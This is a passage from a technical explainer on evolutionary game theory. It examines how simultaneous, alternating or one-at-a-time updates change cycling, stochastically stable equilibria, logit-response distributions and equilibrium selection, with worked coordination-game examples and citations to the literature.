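| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (−2, 2) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (−4, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| 5 | (−4, −4) | (0, −1) |
| 6 | (0, −8) | (1, 0) |

The agents that take turns return to their starting point after six rounds, and their average position over those rounds is exactly (0,0). *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves that, in general, the average approaches the equilibrium under alternating steps but the agents themselves do not. Under simultaneous steps, even the average diverges. Someone who looked only at averages could wrongly conclude that the alternating agents had settled.

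*Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) proves that alternating agents stay within bounds even when their learning rates differ, provided the square root of the product of the rates is small enough. In the game with payoff xy, that square root must be below 2. The agents also stay at least some minimum distance from the equilibrium unless they start there. The difference between spiralling outwards and circling matters for generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial data and another tries to tell it from real data. According to *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021), practitioners widely train the two networks in alternation, even though much of the theory concerns simultaneous steps.

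### Signs that timing causes a cycle

A cycle in real data could come from the timing or from the game. *Characterizing Oscillations in Heterogeneous Populations of Coordinators and Anticoordinators* (Ramazi and Roohi, 2022) describes 42 agents that update one at a time. Some choose A only if enough others do, and the rest choose A only if few enough others do. From some starting points the population never settles, and the number of A players keeps moving between 7 and 12 whatever the order of updates. If all agents prefer to follow the others, updating one at a time always leads to an equilibrium, but updating together can produce two-round cycles.

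| Cause of the cycle | Typical pattern | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents update together | Several switch in the same round, often with a period of two | Enough solo updates |
| Agents take turns in a fixed order | One switches at a time, and the sequence repeats | A random order |
| The game itself | Agents keep switching under any timing | A change in payoffs or in who takes part |

When two agents best-respond at the same time, a two-round cycle is strong evidence that the timing of their updates causes the cycle. Combining one agent's choice in one round with the other agent's choice in the next always gives a pure-strategy equilibrium. In the opening example, these equilibria are (b,a) and (a,b). Two agents in a game without a pure-strategy equilibrium can also cycle when they update together, but never with a period of two.

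Payoffs provide another clue. Agent 1 switches at (a,a) to earn 3 but gets 1, and switches at (b,b) to earn 2 but gets 0. Agents that update together repeatedly earn less than they expected because the others move at the same moment. When agents switch one at a time, each gets the improvement it expected and loses it only when another agent moves.

The most direct test is to change the timing. Holding one agent back for a single round stops the two-agent cycle, and Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues point out that small random disturbances to the agents' responses would also break it. With more agents, stopping a cycle may take many rounds in which only one agent updates, so one failed attempt doesn't show that the game itself keeps the population from settling. The timestamps also have to be finer than the gaps between updates. If a log records prices once an hour, two sellers that take turns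 every ten minutes will appear to change their prices together.

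## Finding the selected equilibrium when one agent updates at a time

If 30 agents play the coordination game and never make mistakes, they stay at all A or all B if they start there. With occasional mistakes, they eventually leave either equilibrium. Sandholm explains that if each update could choose any strategy with positive probability, the process has exactly one stationary distribution, which assigns a probability to each state. Wherever the population starts, the share of time it spends in a state approaches that state's probability.

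When mistakes are rare, the population spends nearly all its time at equilibria, and the share it spends at each depends on how readily it moves from one to another. Suppose it stays at all A for an average of 1,000 days before moving to all B, and at all B for an average of a million days before moving back. It then spends about 0.1% of its time at all A. These shares depend only on the ratio of the two average stays.

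### The first models and their timing

Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if a population that uses it can resist a small group of newcomers who use another. Both A and B meet this condition, so it doesn't distinguish between them. It also covers only one disturbance at a time, whereas under constant disturbances several may happen to push in the same direction. Foster and Young (1990), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, therefore introduced stochastic stability, which depends on where a population spends its time as the noise goes to zero. In their model, the shares of the strategies change continuously and random shocks hit the shares directly, so there are no individual updates.

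Kandori, Mailath and Rob modelled individual agents in discrete periods. In their leading case, all agents switched to the better strategy in the same period, and each then independently made a random change with a small probability. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, drew n agents from a large population each period to play an n-player game. All n chose at the same time. Apart from occasional mistakes, each chose a best response to a sample of past play rather than to the others' current strategies.

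None of these models has agents updating one at a time. The last two still select the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-player games with two strategies, because the result depends on how many mistakes it takes to leave each equilibrium, whether those mistakes happen in one period or over successive updates.

### Counting mistakes

An update is a mistake if the agent chooses something other than a best response. Suppose one agent updates at a time and each update is a mistake with the same small probability ε. The following steps then find the stochastically stable state:

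1. List the resting states, which the population can leave only through a mistake. If play can cycle without mistakes, the whole cycle counts as one resting state.
2. For each ordered pair of resting states, count the fewest mistakes that can take the population from the first to the second. Best responses along the way are free, and agents may update in whatever order helps most.
3. For each resting state, find the least-cost tree into it. A tree consists of one arrow out of every other resting state, arranged so that following the arrows always leads to the chosen state. Its cost is the total number of mistakes on its arrows.
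4. Pick the state with the cheapest tree.

The method uses trees because a state's long-run probability is proportional to a sum over all the trees into it, where each tree contributes the product of its arrows' probabilities. An arrow that needs c mistakes has a probability of roughly ε^c, so as ε shrinks, the trees with the fewest mistakes outweigh all the others.

Each of 30 agents plays the coordination game with all the others. An agent does better with A if at least 20 of its 29 opponents play A, and better with B otherwise. The only resting states are all A and all B.

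Starting from all A, nine mistakes leave 21 agents on A, each of whom sees 20 others on A and would stay. After a tenth mistake, the remaining A players see only 19 others on A. If one of them updates next, it switches to B, and best responses can then take everyone to B. Starting from all B, it takes 20 mistakes before a B player sees 20 others on A and switches without a mistake. With two resting states, each tree has a single arrow. The tree into all B requires 10 mistakes and the tree into all A requires 20, so all B is stochastically stable.

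When agents update one at a time, we can also calculate how strongly the noise favours B. The number of A players changes by at most one per update, so in the long run the population moves from k to k + 1 A players as often as it moves back. Multiplying these balances from k = 0 to k = 30 gives

time at all A / time at all B = (ε / (1 − ε))^(20 − 10).

If 5% of updates are mistakes, the population spends about six trillion times as long at all B as at all A. Sandholm calculated that, with 100 agents and the same rate of mistakes, the population spends nearly all its time in states where at least 88 agents play B. The prediction can therefore be useful even when the rate of mistakes isn't close to zero.

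### A game with three strategies

Young found that the stochastically stable equilibrium need not be risk-dominant in larger games. In the following game, 30 agents choose among X, Y and Z. The table gives the average payoff to the agent choosing the row.

| | Others play X | Others play Y | Others play Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play X | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Play Y | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Play Z | 0 | 5 | 8 |

Z looks like the obvious winner. All Z is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, and Z is also the better choice against an even mix of Z and either rival. But the fewest mistakes needed for each passage are:

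| | To all X | To all Y | To all Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| From all X | – | 4 | 12 |
| From all Y | 26 | – | 12 |
| From all Z | 25 | 11 | – |

The tree into all Y with the least resistance has direct edges from all X and all Z, for a total of 4 + 11 = 15. The least-resistance tree into all Z runs from all X to all Y and from all Y to all Z, for a total of 4 + 12 = 16. For all X, the minimum is 37. All Y is therefore stochastically stable.

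Moving the population from Z to Y takes only 11 mistakes because the mistaken agents choose X. A Z player gets nothing against an X player, while a Y player gets 5, so once 11 agents play X, the remaining Z players do better by switching to Y. If the mistaken agents chose Y instead, the move would take 18 mistakes. Comparing only Y and Z gives this higher number because it leaves out mistakes in favour of X.

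### Radius and coradius

The number of possible trees grows quickly with the number of resting states. *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability...* (Ellison, 2000) gives a shortcut that often avoids comparing them. The radius of a resting state is the fewest mistakes that can take the population out of its basin of attraction. The coradius is the number of mistakes needed to enter that basin from the other resting state that requires the most. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the state is stochastically stable.

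Any tree into another state contains an arrow out of our state, and that arrow's resistance is at least the radius. Replacing it with an arrow from the other state to ours, whose resistance is at most the coradius, gives a tree into our state. Because the radius exceeds the coradius, the new tree has lower total resistance.

With 30 agents, all B passes the test in the coordination game, with a radius of 20 and a coradius of 10. All Y passes in the game with three strategies, with a radius of 12 and a coradius of 11. In a large enough population, a strategy always passes if it is the unique best response whenever at least half of the others play it, because leaving the state where everyone plays it takes mistakes by more than half of the agents, and reaching that state takes mistakes by fewer than half. B has this property in the coordination game. Z does not have it in the game with three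 strategies, since Z earns 4 and Y earns 5 when half of the others play X and half play Z.

A state can be stochastically stable and still fail the radius-coradius test. Suppose it takes 6 mistakes to move from convention P to convention Q and 6 more to move from Q to R. Going back takes 8 mistakes from R to Q and 7 from Q to P. R fails the test because its radius of 8 is smaller than its coradius of 12. But the population can stop at Q on its way to R, so the 12 mistakes don't have to come in a single run. Ellison's modified coradius therefore subtracts the radius of each resting state along the way. Subtracting Q's radius of 6 leaves 6, which is less than 8, so R is stochastically stable. Comparing the trees confirms this, since R's tree needs 12 mistakes, Q's needs 14 and P's needs 15.

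These counts also depend on who interacts with whom. If the 30 agents sit in a ring and play the coordination game only with their two neighbours, an agent prefers A only when both neighbours play A. One mistake is then enough to move the ring from all A to all B, because a neighbour of the mistaken agent may switch to B before that agent switches back, and two adjacent B players keep playing B unless one of them makes a mistake. Returning to all A requires breaking up every adjacent pair of B players, which takes 15 mistakes.

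Since B can spread from a single pair, a population that starts with a random mixture of strategies may converge on B even if no agent makes a mistake. Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, showed that when agents in a large population interact with only a few neighbours, updating in random order is enough for them to coordinate on the risk-dominant strategy.

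### Logit responses and the potential

With only two agents in the coordination game, counting mistakes gives a tie, because one mistake is enough to leave either equilibrium. Logit agents break the tie, because they make fewer mistakes at (B,B), where a mistake lowers an agent's payoff by 2, than at (A,A), where it lowers the payoff by 1.

In earlier work, Blume had analysed logit agents who update one at a time. In games with a potential, their long-run distribution has a simple form. The probability of a profile is proportional to

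exp(beta × its potential).

The proof compares two profiles s and s′ that differ only in agent i's strategy. Let rᵢ be the probability that agent i gets the next update. The population moves from s to s′ if agent i updates and picks its strategy in s′, which has probability

rᵢ × exp(beta × i's payoff at s′) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(beta × payoff) over all of agent i's strategies. The probability of moving back is the same expression with the payoff at s. The others' strategies are identical in both profiles, so rᵢ and Z are the same in both directions. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore exp(beta × i's payoff gain). Because i switches alone, its payoff gain equals the change in the potential.

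Now suppose each profile has a probability proportional to exp(beta × potential). The population then moves from s to s′ exactly as often as from s′ to s, a condition called detailed balance. The condition also holds for profiles that differ in more than one agent's strategy, because the population never moves directly between them. Detailed balance keeps the distribution the same from one update to the next, so this must be the stationary distribution, since there is only one.

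For the two-agent coordination game at beta = 2, the calculation is short:

| Profile | Potential | exp(2 × potential) | Long-run share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| (B,B) | 2 | 54.6 | 85.3% |
| (A,A) | 1 | 7.4 | 11.5% |
| (A,B) | 0 | 1 | 1.6% |
| (B,A) | 0 | 1 | 1.6% |

We can check one pair of states, (B,B) and (A,B), by hand. At (B,B), an updating agent switches to A with probability 1.8%, and 1.8% of 85.3% is 1.5%. At (A,B), the A player switches to B with probability 98.2%, and 98.2% of 1.6% is also about 1.5%. With less noise, the agents spend even more of their time at (B,B). At beta = 4, they spend 98.1% of it there and 1.8% at (A,A).

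The difference in probability between the two equilibria is also more extreme in larger groups. If each agent's payoff is an average over its opponents, the potential is the sum over all pairs divided by the number of opponents each agent has. For 30 agents, the potential is 30 when all play B and 15 when all play A. At beta = 2, two agents are about seven times as likely to both play B as to both play A, but 30 agents are about ten trillion times as likely to all play B as to all play A.

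The formula gives the probability of one profile, and many profiles can have the same number of A players. At beta = 2, all 30 agents play B with probability 56%. Each of the 30 profiles with a single A player is far less likely, but their combined probability is 31%.

The potential also connects the logit result to mistake counting. Between all A and all B, it falls to a minimum of about 9.7, when 20 agents play A. Leaving all A therefore lowers the potential by 5.3, and leaving all B lowers it by 20.3. These drops equal the total payoff losses from the 10 mistakes needed to leave all A and the 20 needed to leave all B. Sandholm compares escaping an equilibrium to swimming upstream. If all mistakes are equally likely, the current is equally strong everywhere and only the distance (the number of mistakes) matters, but for logit agents the strength of the current (the payoff lost with each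 mistake) matters too.

In the coordination game, both measures favour B. Sandholm (2010), in *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability*, proved that this holds generally for two-strategy coordination games in which agents meet at random. The risk-dominant equilibrium is stochastically stable under a wide class of noisy best responses, including equally likely mistakes, logit responses and responses to payoffs with normally distributed errors. The prediction is the same whether one lets the noise vanish or the population grow first.

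### Unequal update rates

The proof of detailed balance also holds when agents update at different rates. The probability that agent i gets the next update is a factor in the probabilities of both the move from s to s′ and the move back, so it cancels. Any fixed, positive update rates therefore lead to the same long-run distribution. Suppose two agents update whenever they visit a platform, one every 20 minutes on average and the other every four hours, on independent Poisson clocks. At beta = 2, they still spend 85.3% of their time at (B,B).

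An agent that updates more often does not pull the population towards a particular equilibrium. Suppose agent 1 makes 90% of the updates and mistakes are rare. To move from (B,B) to (A,A), one agent must choose A by mistake and the other must follow before the first switches back. Agent 1 is nine times as likely to make the mistake, but agent 2 then follows in time only about once in ten tries. If agent 2 makes the mistake, agent 1 follows in time about nine times in ten. The two routes are therefore equally common.

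Unequal update rates make passages between (A,A) and (B,B) rarer. For a given total number of updates, passages happen about 36% as often as they would if both agents updated equally often. The reduction is the same in both directions, so the ratio of passages one way to passages the other way does not change.

With more than two agents, we have to track complete profiles, because which agents play A matters as well as how many. The balance between each pair of profiles still holds, and the rates still cancel.

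The result describes only the long run, and the update rates can greatly affect how soon the population gets there. The proof also requires each agent's rate to be fixed. If agents update more often when they earn little, for example, an agent's rate may differ between s and s′, in which case it no longer cancels. The proof doesn't cover joint updates either, because the payoff gains of agents who switch together need not add up to the change in the potential.

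### Games without a potential

If a game has no potential, even fixed update rates can affect the long-run distribution. In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails. Agent 1 wins 1 from agent 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. The last agent to update usually wins. At beta = 2, the coins match half the time if both agents update equally often, but 89% of the time if agent 1 makes 90% of the updates.

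Matching pennies has no pure-strategy equilibrium, so the noise has none to select. If a game has several equilibria but no potential, as with X, Y and Z, we can still use trees to find the stochastically stable one. Fixed rates don't change which equilibrium this is, because they don't change how many mistakes each passage requires.

For logit agents, however, Alós-Ferrer and Netzer showed that the weight of a mistake is the payoff the agent gives up. The minimum-weight tree into all Z has a total weight of about 15, and the one into all Y about 30, so all Z is stochastically stable. Only 11 mistakes led from Z to Y, but they involve large losses. An agent that plays X when everyone else plays Z gives up its entire payoff of 8, and logit agents very rarely do this.

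## Recomputing the selection when several agents update together

The calculation with the potential assumes that agents update one at a time. When several switch together, their gains may not add up to the change in the potential, so we next check whether joint updates change the prediction.

### The waste of a joint move

Alós-Ferrer and Netzer measure how unlikely a joint move is by its waste:

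waste = the sum, over all agents that update, of (payoff of the agent's best response − payoff of the strategy it picks).

Both payoffs are calculated against the others' old strategies. Suppose both agents in the coordination game update at (B,B) and both pick A. Each gives up 2 against the other's old strategy, B, so the move has a waste of 4, even though both agents now earn 4 instead of 2. An agent that updates but keeps its strategy can also add to the waste. If both agents update at (A,B) and neither switches, the A player gives up 2 and the B player gives up 1, for a waste of 3.

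When beta is high, a logit agent picks a strategy whose payoff is L below the best available with probability roughly exp(−beta × L). Agents that update together choose independently, so their probabilities multiply and their losses add. A joint move therefore has probability roughly exp(−beta × waste), where waste is the agents' total loss, times the probability that this set of agents updates together.

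The tree method needs only small changes. The trees now include every profile, not only the resting states. Each arrow must be a move that some set of agents can make in a single period, and it is weighted by the waste of that move. If different sets could make the same move, the weight is the smallest waste among them. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer proved that a profile is stochastically stable if and only if one of its trees has the least total waste of all the trees. This holds for any update process in which every agent sometimes updates.

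The calculation does not depend on how often a set of agents updates. As the noise goes to zero, exp(−beta × waste) also goes to zero, while the probability that a given set updates stays the same. A joint update that happens once in a million periods therefore counts as much as one that happens every other period. At any particular noise level, the frequency does matter, as the next example shows.

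### Three agents with a common payoff

Three agents each choose 0 or 1. They all receive 10 if nobody plays 1, 8 if one agent does, 0 if two do, and 9 if all three do. Since the payoff is common, it is also the game's potential function. The equilibria are all-0 and all-1, and all-0 is better for everybody.

| Others playing 1 | Payoff from 0 | Payoff from 1 | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 2 for picking 1 |
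| One | 8 | 0 | 8 for picking 1 |
| Two | 0 | 9 | 9 for picking 0 |

If agents update one at a time, leaving all-0 takes two mistakes. The first wastes 2 and the second wastes 8, for a total of 10. The third agent's best response is then to switch to 1. Leaving all-1 takes one mistake, which wastes 9, and the other two agents then switch to 0 without further mistakes. The tree into all-0 has a waste of 9 and the tree into all-1 has a waste of 10, so the noise selects all-0.

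Suppose that all three agents sometimes update together. At all-0, each agent sees nobody playing 1 and gives up only 2 by switching to it, so a direct jump to all-1 wastes 6. The total waste is only 4 if two agents switch together and the third follows later on its own. Bosshard, who describes this example from the work of Coucheney and colleagues, gives the figure for the direct jump, 6. Both figures are below 9, the waste required to leave all-1, which joint updates do not reduce. The noise therefore now selects all-1, where everyone earns less.

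The payoff of 0 when two agents play 1 protected all-0. After one mistake, an agent that updates alone can see that switching would lead to this payoff, but agents that switch in the same period cannot.

Even rare joint updates can have this effect. Suppose all three agents update together in a small share of periods and one random agent updates in the rest. At beta = 2 and without joint updates, the group spends about 7 times as long at all-0 as at all-1. If 1% of periods have a joint update, it spends roughly 300 times as long at all-1 as at all-0. The two states are equally common if a joint update happens about once in 37,000 periods. At beta = 1, they are equally common if one happens about once in 270 periods. So the less noisy the agents are (the higher beta is), the rarer joint updates have to be for all-0 to remain the usual state.

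### When the prediction survives

Joint updates may lead a population to the wrong equilibrium, but they seldom make it settle on a profile that isn't an equilibrium. In a potential game with separable updates and unique best responses, only equilibria can be stochastically stable. To show this, Bosshard takes a tree leading into a profile that is not an equilibrium and reroutes it along a path of best responses to one that is. The new arrows have no waste, whereas the deleted arrow out of the equilibrium had some, so the new tree has less total waste.

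The equilibrium with the highest potential is also selected when there are only two agents, who sometimes update alone and sometimes together. The three-agent game therefore has the fewest agents possible for a counterexample of this kind.

For larger groups, Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2015), in *Robust stochastic stability*, looked for equilibria that stay selected under any update process and any way of breaking ties. With logit agents, the profiles with the highest potential have this property if the game meets three conditions:

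- Each agent has two strategies.
- The game is symmetric, so it makes no difference which agent is which.
- The game is supermodular, which here means that switching to a strategy never becomes less attractive when more of the others use it.

The coordination game meets all three with any number of agents, because A's advantage over B rises with the share of the others on A. The three-agent game fails the last one, because an agent's gain from switching from 0 to 1 doesn't always rise with the number of others playing 1. The switch changes its payoff by −2 if none of the others plays 1, by −8 if one does, and by +9 if both do.

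Under supermodularity, agents lose less in total by switching one at a time than by switching together, so allowing them to switch together cannot change the selection. Suppose 30 agents play B, with payoffs averaged over opponents. If 20 of them switch to A one at a time, the first loses 2, each later one loses less, and their losses total 20.3. If the same 20 switch in one period, each loses 2, for a total of 40. In the three-agent game, however, the second agent to pick 1 loses 8 if it moves after the first but only 2 if they move together, so switching together reduces the total loss.

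If all mistakes are equally likely, a weaker condition than supermodularity is enough. It is known as strategic complementarity.

When a game fails these conditions, the prediction can still hold if joint updates are rare enough. Marden and Shamma (2012), in *Revisiting log-linear learning*, wanted to use logit agents to control systems of many machines, where strict turn-taking is unrealistic. They constructed variants, including one in which agents update independently, that allow simultaneous updates but still select only the profiles with the highest potential.

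The three-agent game shows roughly how rare the updates must be. If each agent updates with probability p in each period, a given pair updates together about p times as often as a given agent updates alone. When p is fixed, this factor has no effect in the limit as the noise vanishes. But if p = exp(−c × beta), so that updates become rarer as the noise falls, the second agent adds c to the resistance of a joint move. Leaving all-0 through a joint mistake by two agents then has resistance 4 + c instead of 4, which exceeds 9 when c is greater than 5.

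At beta = 2, each agent therefore updates less than once in about 22,000 periods. This need not be slow in real time, because a period only has to be long enough to count two updates as simultaneous. If a period lasts a millisecond, each agent can update about once every 22 seconds.

*From Game-theoretic Multi-agent Log Linear Learning to Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also proves that a process with independent updates selects only the highest potential, but the proof needs additional assumptions about the game. In *Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams*, Donmez, Unlu and Sayin (2023) studied agents with a common payoff that must learn the value of their actions in an environment that changes in response to them. The agents update either one at a time or independently and come close to the best equilibrium, and Donmez and colleagues quantify the remaining error. The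 three-agent game is a simple case of such a team, and it implies that this error does not always vanish as the noise goes to zero if the agents keep updating independently with a fixed probability.

### Two agents that always update together

Even when joint updates don't change which equilibrium is selected, they can change how much time agents spend there. When the two agents in the coordination game update one at a time at beta = 2, they spend 85.3% of the time at (B,B) and 3.1% mismatched. We can compare this with the case where both update in every period.

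The calculation uses the two independent chains that caused endless swapping among agents without noise. In each chain, a choice of A follows an A with probability 88.1% and follows a B with probability 1.8%. If a is the long-run share of A in a chain, then

a = 0.881a + 0.018(1 − a), which gives a = 13.1%.

The two choices made in the same period belong to different chains. The noise gradually erases any connection between the chains' starting points, so in the long run the two choices are independent. The probability of (B,B) is therefore 0.869 × 0.869, or 75.5%. The probability of (A,A) is 0.131 × 0.131, or 1.7%, which leaves 22.8% for the two mismatched outcomes combined.

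The table also has a column for agents that both update in half of the periods and update alone in the other half.

| | One at a time | Together half the time | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| (B,B) | 85.3% | 83.3% | 75.5% |
| (A,A) | 11.5% | 9.5% | 1.7% |
| Mismatch | 3.1% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| Each agent plays A | 13.1% | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Average payoff | 2.22 | 2.16 | 1.92 |

Each agent plays A equally often in all three cases. With two agents, the probability that an updating agent picks A depends only on how often the other plays A, not on when the other last updated. The equation for a is therefore the same for any update process in which chance alone decides who updates. The frequency of A alone can't distinguish the three columns, although agents that always update together earn less than the 2 they would get if both stuck to B.

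With less noise, the gap narrows because both chains spend almost all their time at (B,B). At beta = 4, the share is 96.4% for agents that always update together and 98.1% for agents that update one at a time.

### Two equally good equilibria

The gap remains when neither equilibrium has an advantage. Suppose both agents get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Each chain then spends half its time at A and half at B, and the chains are independent, so the agents mismatch half the time at any value of beta. Agents that update one at a time mismatch only 1.8% of the time at beta = 4, and this share goes to zero as the noise vanishes.

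Lower noise only makes the agents change pattern less often. At beta = 4, they alternate between matching and swapping strategies back and forth, and each stretch lasts about 28 periods on average. At beta = 8, each stretch lasts about 1,500 periods. Over a few hundred periods, two agents might therefore look perfectly coordinated or completely unable to coordinate, although they follow the same rule in both cases.

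Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012) proved in *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local Interaction Games* that when both agents update together, all four profiles are equally likely in the long run in any two-agent coordination game without a risk-dominant strategy. This holds even if one equilibrium has higher payoffs than the other, as long as an agent that deviates alone loses the same amount at both.

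A few solo updates are enough to restore coordination when the noise is low. If the agents update together in 90% of periods and alone in the rest, they mismatch 21% of the time at beta = 4 but 0.6% of the time at beta = 8. One solo update usually ends the swapping, and mistakes that restart it are rare at beta = 8.

### Networks of agents

Auletta and colleagues extended the two-chain argument to networks in which each agent plays a two-player potential game with each neighbour. The argument works if the network is bipartite, meaning that the agents can be divided into two groups with all interactions between the groups, as when buyers deal only with sellers. A ring with an even number of agents is bipartite because odd-numbered agents have only even-numbered neighbours.

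If everyone in a bipartite network updates in every period, the process splits into two chains. One links the first group's choices in odd periods with the second group's choices in even periods, and the other links the first group's choices in even periods with the second group's in odd periods. Within a chain, only one group moves at a time, and its members do not play each other, so their gains add up to the change in the potential even though they move together. Each chain therefore has the same long-run distribution as a network whose agents update one at a time, and the average number of agents that play each strategy is also the same.

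In other networks, the average can change. Suppose three agents all play the coordination game with each other at beta = 2 and add up their payoffs. Each plays A 0.29% of the time if they update one at a time, but 0.05% of the time if they always update together. Auletta and colleagues give a limit on how far the averages can differ, based on which links must be removed to make the network bipartite. Here the limit is a factor of about nine million, while the actual factor is about six. The limit is useful only when agents are much noisier or the links to remove have very low stakes.

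### Random matching

In a 1996 model by Robson and Vega-Redondo, agents meet one random partner per period, whereas the agents so far have responded to everyone they play with. Those who update compare the average payoff of that period's A players with that of its B players and adopt the more successful strategy unless they make a mistake. Lucky meetings can take the population to the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

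Suppose 30 agents play the coordination game this way, all of them update in every period, and each makes a mistake 5% of the time. If everyone is playing B and two agents pick A by mistake, they will probably meet B players and earn nothing. But if they meet each other, they earn 4 each while everyone else earns 2, and the whole population switches to A. With three A players, only two of them need to meet. Including such cases, the population jumps from all B to all A about once every 44 periods.

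Moving back from A to B is much harder. Starting from all A, B players can do better on average than A players only if there are at least seven of them and most or all of them meet A players. This happens about once in 4,400 periods, so the population spends about 99% of its time at A.

If only one agent updates per period, a lucky meeting between A players can lead at most one agent to switch to A, and the partners change before the next update. Such meetings have to happen many times before A becomes the better choice on average. Two A players meet with probability 1 in 29. Four A players do better than the B players only if all four are paired with each other, which has probability 1 in 261. With the same payoffs and the same rate of mistakes, the population now spends nearly all its time close to all B.

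Miękisz proved in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players* that the second result is general. For a low, fixed rate of mistakes, a large enough population that updates one agent at a time will mostly play the risk-dominant strategy. When everyone updates together, rare mistakes favour the payoff-dominant one. Miękisz states this for populations of every size, but another of his theorems gives an exception for very small ones. In the coordination game, the exception applies to four agents, because a single B player among them earns 3 while the three A players average 2.67.

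If the population stays at 30 and mistakes become extremely rare, A eventually wins even when agents update one at a time. A long run of lucky meetings is improbable, but its probability doesn't depend much on the rate of mistakes, whereas the seven mistakes needed to leave all A become less likely as that rate falls. A larger population needs a longer run of luck, so mistakes have to be rarer still for A to win.

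The effect of timing also depends on how much luck in matching affects payoffs. In the model by Kandori and colleagues, the risk-dominant equilibrium is selected even though everyone updates together, because each agent's payoff is an average over all possible partners, so two A players in a population of B players always do badly. Many rounds of matching between updates have a similar effect, because good and bad luck average out.

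Miękisz also proved that agents that update independently behave like agents that update one at a time if each one's chance of updating in a period is below the mistake rate divided by the cube of the population size. For 30 agents and a 5% mistake rate, this means each agent updates less than once every 540,000 periods on average. The condition is sufficient but may be far stricter than necessary, and Miękisz does not determine where between the two extremes the population moves from B to A.

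## Checking the kind of noise and the time available

The predictions so far assume either that all mistakes are equally likely or that mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer. They also describe long-run behavior, which the population may not last long enough to reach.

### Mistakes that depend on the state

Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, objected that mistakes need not be equally common in every state. If mistakes are experiments, agents already earning the game's highest payoff have little reason to experiment. If they are errors in calculation, they should be more common in complicated situations.

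Take again the 30 agents that update one at a time, but let them err with probability a when A is the better choice and with probability b when B is. Leaving all A still takes 10 mistakes and leaving all B 20, so

time at all A / time at all B = (b / (1 − b))^20 × ((1 − a) / a)^10.

When a and b are both 5%, the population spends six trillion times as long at all B as at all A. If b stays at 5% and a falls to 1 in 362, it spends equal time at each. If a falls to 1 in 1,000, it spends about 26,000 times as long at all A as at all B.

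Bergin and Lipman proved that such reversals are always possible. For any long-run outcome of the process without mistakes, such as staying at one resting state or ending up at each of several with given probabilities, some set of mistake rates, as small as one likes, leads to almost exactly that outcome. Suppose there are two resting states, all A and all B. If agents never err at all A, the population stays there forever once it arrives, and the same is true of all B. Shifting mistakes gradually from one state to the other moves the share of time at all A through every value between 0 and 1. A fixed-point theorem extends the argument to any number of resting states. However, rare mistakes can't keep the population anywhere that isn't a resting state.

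The reversal also requires the mistake rates to fall at different speeds as the noise vanishes. Bergin and Lipman point out that if one rate is always a fixed multiple of the other, the selected equilibrium is the same as with equal rates. Suppose agents err 5% of the time when B is better and a twentieth as often when A is better. The population then spends 2.7 times as long at all A as at all B. But if both rates fall to a tenth of these values, it spends about nine billion times as long at all B as at all A.

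### Restricting noise by its source

Mistakes have causes, which restrict how their rates can vary. Logit agents, for example, make a mistake less often the more it would lower their payoff. In *How Noise Matters*, Blume (1994) studied a broader restriction in two-strategy coordination games with random matching. The odds of choosing A over B may depend only on the difference in payoffs, and reversing the difference must reverse the odds. An agent that picks A nine times in ten when A's payoff is 1 higher must therefore pick B nine times in ten when B's payoff is 1 higher. Every noisy best response with this symmetry selects the risk-dominant equilibrium in a large enough population, even if different agents follow different rules. For any rule without the symmetry, Blume constructs a coordination game in which that rule selects the other equilibrium.

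The agents in Bergin and Lipman's example break this symmetry, because they err at different rates even when the payoff loss is the same. Whether real agents do so depends on why they err. Van Damme and Weibull (2002), in *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities*, let agents choose how carefully to avoid mistakes, weighing the cost of control against the payoff they could lose. Agents then err less at the risk-dominant equilibrium, which restores the original prediction. According to *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005), this result depends on agents considering their payoff losses when they decide how careful to be, and control costs are not essential to it.

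In the coordination game, agents that guard against losses err more at (A,A), where a mistake loses less payoff, but agents that experiment when their payoff is low err more at (B,B). With two agents, a single mistake can end either equilibrium, so the agents settle at the equilibrium where mistakes are rarer. In a larger group, leaving all A takes only half as many mistakes as leaving all B, so the group settles at all A only if mistakes are rarer there by enough to make up for this. One can test which kind of agent one has by placing copies at each equilibrium and counting how often they deviate.

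### When every noisy best response agrees

Sandholm found when the exact rule doesn't affect which strategy is selected in a two-strategy coordination game. He calls a strategy stochastically dominant if, for every payoff margin, it beats the other strategy by at least that margin over at least as large a range of population shares as the other strategy beats it. Apart from ties, a strategy is selected under every noisy best response rule in which a mistake that loses more payoff is never more likely if and only if the strategy is stochastically dominant. In the coordination game, B beats A by at least 0.5 whenever up to half of the others play A, while A beats B by at least 0.5 only when more than five sixths do. B also has the larger range at every other margin. With random matching, payoffs change linearly with the population share, so the risk-dominant strategy is always stochastically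 dominant.

Nonlinear payoffs can make the rules disagree. Suppose hunting hare always pays 2, but a stag hunt succeeds only if two other randomly chosen agents also hunt stag. If a share x hunts stag and a success pays s, stag then pays s × x² on average. Sandholm calculated which equilibrium each of three rules selects in this game:

| Payoff s from a successful stag hunt | Equally likely mistakes | Logit responses | Payoffs seen with normally distributed errors |
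|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Hare | Hare | Hare |
| 5.75 | Hare | Hare | Stag |
| 7 | Hare | Stag | Stag |
| 8.5 | Stag | Stag | Stag |

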